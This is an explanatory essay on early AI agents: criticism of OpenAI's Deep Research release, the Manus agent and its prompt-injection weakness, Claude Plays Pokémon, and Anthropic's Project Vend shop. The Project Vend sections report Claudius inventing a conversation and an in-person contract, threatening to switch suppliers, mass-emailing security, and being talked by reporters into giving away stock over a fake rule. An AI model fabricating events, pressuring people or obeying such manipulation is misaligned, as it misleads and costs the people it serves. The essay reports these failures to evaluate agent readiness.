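Mowshowitz didn't think price was the right place to draw the line, because anyone who wanted Deep Research for a bad purpose could pay the $200 and open several accounts to get around the monthly limit. Deep Research also gave the public its first access to the full o3 model, and OpenAI had published no safety information about that model. He saw the release as strongly against the spirit of commitments AI companies made at the White House and in Seoul to report on the safety of significant new models. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, agreed that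 releasing products in stages was valuable but said this didn't mean "anything goes" so long as the customer pays $200 a month.

Mowshowitz also complained that OpenAI had apparently not used Deep Research when testing o3-mini, a smaller model whose system card it had published two days before the launch. A model that seems harmless alone may be more dangerous when Deep Research can gather information for it. He wanted OpenAI to include Deep Research in its tests of every new model.

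Mowshowitz thought the product was probably safe, and he had some sympathy with OpenAI's hurry. He guessed that the company was responding to DeepSeek's r1 model, but stressed that nobody had confirmed this. But the precedent bothered him, because he expected that if OpenAI cut this corner under moderate pressure, it would do worse when the pressure and the stakes were higher.

OpenAI published its *Deep Research System Card* (2025) on 25 February, about three weeks after the launch. In it, the company states that it did rigorous safety testing before Pro users got access. Publishing the card kept OpenAI's promise and supports its claim that it never skipped the tests. But it doesn't answer Mowshowitz's objection, because paying customers used the model for those three weeks while outsiders had no way to check the company's work.

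### Manus and its publicity

Manus launched on 6 March 2025 with a demonstration video and a small number of invitations. According to ChinaTalk, resellers were reportedly asking 50,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $7,000 to $14,000) for an invitation code, though it wasn't clear that anyone had paid. Its makers reported that Manus beat Deep Research on GAIA, a test of how well AI assistants handle real-world questions, scoring 57.7% to Deep Research's 47.6% on the hardest level.

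People soon worked out what Manus was built from. KrASIA's *5 things to know about Manus, the AI agent everyone’s debating* reported that co-founder Ji Yichao had confirmed it ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and modified versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. His team had added a virtual computer, an open-source program for operating a browser, and many other tools. Critics call a product like this a wrapper because it is mainly a scaffold around another company's model.

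In *The Manus Marketing Madness*, published on 10 March, Mowshowitz wrote that there was "not much to see" at the core of Manus, though he considered it a sign of things to come. He was harsher a few days later in *AI #107*, where he answered fans who had called Manus the best general agent available by saying that it was neither the best nor available. He described it as slow and glitchy, and said that it lost money on each use, broke the terms of service of the models it relied on, and made no attempt to resist prompt injection. He said its makers had tuned it for a few tasks that would look good when influencers showed them off, and admitted that the marketing was well done. He suspected that other companies had reached the same level or better and had decided to keep working quietly.

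Ball had used Manus himself, on a borrowed account. In Hyperdimensional's *Why Manus Matters*, he called it the best general-purpose computer-use agent he had tried. It succeeded on its first attempt at the Amtrak booking that Operator kept failing, although he stopped before paying because he didn't trust the company with his card. It also lost track of one job and got stuck in an endless loop on another. He had given it only two tasks. For research, he would have picked Deep Research "any day". In ChinaTalk's *Manus a DeepSeek moment*, another participant in the discussion thought Manus might be slightly better or slightly worse than Operator.

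Ball and Mowshowitz agreed that Manus contained no technical breakthrough, but disagreed about why a little-known Chinese startup had released it first. Ball thought American firms were too distracted by the race to human-level AI, and too afraid of lawsuits and regulators, to turn existing models into products. He praised Manus for having "the chutzpah to ship" without guardrails, since companies discover many security problems only through real use. Mowshowitz replied that no sane person would use such a product for the jobs where it had an advantage, because those jobs involve acting on the open web with the user's accounts, where prompt injection does the most harm. He also doubted that legal worries would hold back an American startup, since many were already building wrappers.

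Ball's test counts against the claim that Manus was only publicity, because Manus completed a real errand that OpenAI's agent couldn't. But two tasks are too few to establish that it was the best agent, and Mowshowitz had the stronger argument on security, since even Ball wouldn't give Manus his card number.

Tyler Cowen made a bolder claim than Ball. In Marginal Revolution's *The political economy of Manus AI* (2025), he wrote that early reports consistently showed Manus to be "for real, and ahead of its American counterparts", if still glitchy. He also asked whether Americans would give Chinese agents wide access to their computers. Mowshowitz called Cowen's opening "a rather silly way of summarizing the situation". Cowen then endorsed a post by the biomedical researcher Derya Unutmaz, who had raised his estimate of the chance of human-level AI by the end of 2025 from 90% to 95% because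 of Manus. Mowshowitz now trusted Unutmaz's earlier review of Deep Research less. That review was one of the warmest the tool received, and it called the tool's reports on two cancer cases impeccable.

*AI #107* expands on what Mowshowitz meant by a sign of things to come. He expected other startups to release similar agents soon, especially since OpenAI had just released tools for building them, which he considered far more important than Manus. He asked readers not to panic when one of those startups turned out to be Chinese. He also shared Ball's wider worry that America might be slow to put AI to use, and he was puzzled that the products people could buy lagged so far behind the models.

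Ball suspected that everyone would soon forget Manus, and Mowshowitz thought other companies were right to fear that the big labs would crush such products. About eight months after the launch, Manus was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. Customers clearly found more in the later product than "not much to see" would suggest, though that doesn't prove the March preview was any good.

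Manus moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta for about $2 billion, but an investigation by China's commerce ministry soon overshadowed the deal (UTS, 2026). China then blocked the sale and ordered the companies to restore things to how they were before. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* treats the decision as a test of how far a state's authority extends over a company that has moved abroad.

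## Long public experiments: Claude Plays Pokémon and Project Vend

Two experiments with Claude, the livestreamed Claude Plays Pokémon and the office shop in Project Vend, went on for weeks or months. By comparison, Ball judged Manus on two errands, and Nearcyan spent eight hours with computer use.

Mowshowitz wrote much less about Pokémon than about the Project Vend shop. His review of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7* (2025), has only a few lighthearted lines on the game. He called it "everyone's favorite benchmark", repeated Amanda Askell's joke that human-level AI now meant any model that could catch Mewtwo (a rare creature in the game), and noted that attempts with older models had mostly gone badly. He drew no conclusion there about planning or memory, but other people who watched the stream did.

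### How Claude plays Pokémon

In Pokémon Red, the player explores towns and caves, trains creatures to fight, and wins badges by beating eight gym leaders. David Hershey of Anthropic, who built Claude Plays Pokémon, told Engadget for *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay* that he wanted to understand how Claude handles very long tasks.

The scaffold gives Claude roughly the information a human player would have. According to the blogger Justis Mills, the scaffold reads some values from the game's memory, such as the player's location and the health of each creature, so that Claude doesn't have to keep opening menus. Claude writes out its reasoning, which viewers can read, and then chooses which buttons to press. A full game is too long for the model to take in at once, so Claude keeps notes in files and consults them later. In early versions, a second copy of Claude regularly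 criticised the first one's play.

Claude 3.5 stalled in the starting town. Claude 3.7 had won three badges by the time Futurism covered the stream, but it took 78 hours to get through Mt. Moon, an early cave. Bradshaw (2025), in *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, thought Claude's notes helped it find its way and blamed the delays on poor planning. Claude could train its creatures or move forward, but it couldn't plan one around the other. It would also wrongly decide that it had reached a goal and delete its notes about how to get there, as it did with its notes on Mt. Moon.

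### From Mt. Moon to the end of the game

Later models got much further and then got stuck in new places. Claude Opus 4.5 needed about 29,000 steps, each a round of reasoning and action, to reach an office building called Silph Co., and it spent another 50,000 steps inside. The way forward required a key card lying on the floor, but Opus 4.5 treated objects on the ground as worthless and often mistook the card for a bystander. It searched the same floors for weeks before picking up the card for no obvious reason. It spent a further 112,000 steps in a mansion full of switches and barriers, partly because it wrote its mistakes into its notes and then relied on them.

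Opus 4.5 finally reached Victory Road, the last cave, where the player has to push boulders onto switches, but it couldn't see the switches. Opus 4.6 reached the same cave in about 30,000 steps, compared with roughly 200,000 for its predecessor, and then stayed there for months. Poor vision may not have been the only problem. Opus 4.6 sometimes noticed that one floor tile looked different but dismissed it as decoration, and it once wrote down what a switch looked like but later erased the note while tidying its files.

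Opus 4.7 recognised the switches and finished the game in May 2026. Viewers who had followed all three runs didn't consider the model a big improvement over Opus 4.6.

This makes the furthest point reached a poor measure of progress. Opus 4.6 got no further than Opus 4.5, although it needed less than a sixth of the steps. By the same measure, Opus 4.7 looks like a breakthrough because it got past the one obstacle that had stopped the others. The slow progress of 2025 was good evidence that Claude 3.7 was bad at planning and maintaining its notes, but it was a poor guide to how long those weaknesses would last.

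### Gemini's head start

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025, a year before Claude finished the nearly identical Pokémon Red. But Gemini had a more helpful scaffold, which at various times included a map of the area, route-finding and a helper for boulder puzzles.

The developer of Gemini's scaffold also kept changing it during the run. That developer isn't part of Google's team in the way Hershey is part of Anthropic's.

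*Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* (2025) quotes his defence that this wasn't cheating because he improved Gemini's general reasoning and gave it no walkthroughs. He said the closest he came to giving a hint was telling Gemini to talk to one character twice, which a bug in the game made necessary. He also pointed out that Claude's scaffold had been refined in similar ways before its stream began.

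The two runs therefore differ in both model and scaffold. *Research Notes* (2025) describes an attempt to separate the two effects by running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on Hershey's basic scaffold, which strengthened its anonymous author's view that results depend heavily on the tools. Gemini later finished the game with a scaffold comparable to Claude's, about two months before Claude did, which is a much smaller lead than a year.

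### The shop in Anthropic's office

For Project Vend, Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, to have Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a shop for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the shop as a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Claude, which the staff nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

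Claudius could search the web, change prices, keep notes and talk to customers on Slack, the office messaging service. It also had an email tool for ordering stock and asking people to fill the shelves, but the tool couldn't send emails outside the experiment. Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius, and Andon Labs employees did the physical work.

Claudius was good at finding suppliers, including two for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, and it refused requests for harmful substances. It was much worse at making money:

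- An employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and others wanted one too. Claudius quoted prices without checking its costs and sold the cubes at a loss.
- A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. Claudius said it would keep the request in mind.
- It told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.
- It sold Coke Zero for $3 beside a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out.
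- It gave Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up about 99% of its customers. It announced an end to discount codes and was offering them again within days.

The shop lost money, and its biggest single drop in value came from the metal cubes. Mowshowitz later put the project's early losses at about $2,000.

On 31 March 2025, Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee called Sarah. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After staff objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then realized it was 1 April, recorded an imaginary meeting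 in which security explained everything as an April Fool's joke, and resumed selling snacks.

Anthropic doesn't know what caused this or why it stopped. The company had misled Claudius about parts of the set-up, such as by telling it that its Slack messages were emails, but could not show that this was the trigger.

### "Super fixable"

In *AI #123* (2025), Mowshowitz thought Claudius had done an okay job in some ways, but he was most concerned that it didn't reliably learn from its mistakes. He strongly endorsed Anthropic's view that many of the mistakes were "super fixable" and came mainly from a poor scaffold or a mismatch with the model's training. Anthropic had trained Claude to be a helpful assistant, so it tended to agree when people asked for discounts.

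Anthropic proposed firmer instructions, better search, software for keeping track of customers and, eventually, training that rewarded sound business decisions. It thought the experiment suggested that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon", since an AI only has to be competitive with people at a lower cost. Mowshowitz similarly distinguished people who see a failure and conclude that AI can't do something from those who conclude that it can't do it yet and can see how it will.

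A harder problem, in his view, was that customers were trying to exploit Claudius, one mistake could be expensive, and Claudius was not paranoid or cautious enough. He thought this was largely because nobody had set it up to be.

### The second phase

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report, from December 2025, is a fairly good test of this argument. Anthropic replaced Claude 3.7 with Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and added many of the tools it had proposed. It didn't train a model for the job or add new defences against manipulation. It also gave Claudius two AI agents as colleagues, a chief executive called Seymour Cash and a merchandise maker called Clothius.

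| Problem in the first phase | What Anthropic changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Selling below cost | Claudius could always see what it had paid, and had to research a price before quoting it | Loss-making weeks became rare |
| Unrealistic delivery promises | Claudius had to check delivery times | Longer but more realistic waits |
| Discounts and gifts | Firmer instructions and a chief executive | About 80% fewer discounts and half as many gifts, but more refunds and store credit |
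| Believing whatever customers said | No new defences | Staff could still fool it |

The business had four machines by then, in San Francisco, New York and London. Mowshowitz reported in December that the business had made up its losses and reached a net profit of about $2,000.

Dull procedures helped most, and Anthropic concluded that "bureaucracy matters" because a checklist works as a memory of past mistakes. This is a good answer to Mowshowitz's worry about learning, because Claudius didn't have to remember losing money on tungsten if it had to look up the cost every time.

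The chief executive, Seymour Cash, was much less useful. Anthropic suspected that the shop had made money in spite of Seymour, who refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to go easy on customers but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and unlike discounts, both gave up all the revenue from a sale. Some nights the two agents drifted into long exchanges about "eternal transcendence". They ran on the same underlying model, so Seymour had many of the weaknesses it was supposed to correct in Claudius.

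Claudius also remained easy to trick. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price set in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until someone told them about a 1958 American law that bans trading in onion futures. During a vote on what to name the chief executive, one employee claimed without evidence that a whole department had voted the same way. Claudius accepted the claim and eventually announced that an employee named Mihir was the company's actual chief executive.

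Reporters at the Wall Street Journal did more damage in a three-week trial, during which Claudius gave away a PlayStation and ordered a live fish, according to the newspaper's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025). FlowingData (2025) quotes the article's account of how Rob Barry, the newspaper's director of data journalism, told Claudius that it was breaking an invented company rule and had to stop charging, and Claudius cut every price to zero. *AI vending machine lost $1,000 to social engineering* (Toohey, 2025) reports that Claudius finished more than $1,000 in the red.

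Mowshowitz joked that the contrast explained press coverage of AI: the journalists saw a disaster because the shop didn't work, and Anthropic saw a success because it had found problems to fix. Both judgements seem reasonable. The reporters found plenty of the weaknesses Anthropic was looking for, but an AI that gives away a shop's stock when someone cites a fake rule isn't ready to serve strangers.

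Mowshowitz was therefore right that better tools and models could fix the ordinary trading mistakes, which they did within months. He was also right about the harder problem, but it's still unclear whether a better set-up can solve it, because Anthropic hadn't yet tried to build defences against it. The reporters tested the set-ups from both phases, so the losses in their tests don't reflect the newer one alone.

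Andon Labs has since moved on to a café and a retail store. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that AI does better with simpler businesses, and that vending machines are still among the best. A newer agent, Vendo, refused when Fortune's staff asked it for firearms and marijuana. This is weak evidence that agents have become harder to trick, since Claudius had refused dangerous requests from the start and lost money on harmless-sounding ones.

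### The value of one long run

Andon Labs had already tested models on a simulated vending business, but a benchmark designer would probably not have included onion futures or a disputed election for chief executive. Real customers came up with both. Some faults also take time to appear. Claudius promised to abolish discount codes but was offering them again a few days later, so a tester who stopped after the promise would have wrongly recorded that it learned from criticism.

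It is much harder to tell from such a run why the results improved. Between the two phases of Project Vend, Anthropic changed the model, the instructions and the tools, and opened more machines. Andon Labs bought a laser etcher, which made some of the tungsten cubes profitable. Anthropic's staff had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, so discounts may have fallen partly because fewer people were asking. And the agents still needed a great deal of human help to stock the shelves and get out of trouble, so a $2,000 profit doesn't mean that the shop could have run without people.

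Luck matters as well. If Opus 4.5 had the same small chance of picking up the key card at every step it spent in Silph Co., a single wait of 50,000 steps would be compatible, at the 95% level, with a true average wait of anywhere from about 14,000 to nearly 2 million steps. Opus 4.7 got lucky when it threw away an item that teaches a creature to dig its way out of caves. Earlier models had used that ability when they were confused and lost much of their progress each time.

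Claude's training data also included walkthroughs of Pokémon Red, as every large model's did, so its success partly reflects recall of the game. Opus 4.7 also had a different scaffold from its predecessors. It could zoom in on the screen, save screenshots for reference and press more buttons in a single step, so its step count is hard to compare with theirs. Running the older models several times each with the same tools would allow a fairer comparison, but a run can take months and costs too much to repeat casually.
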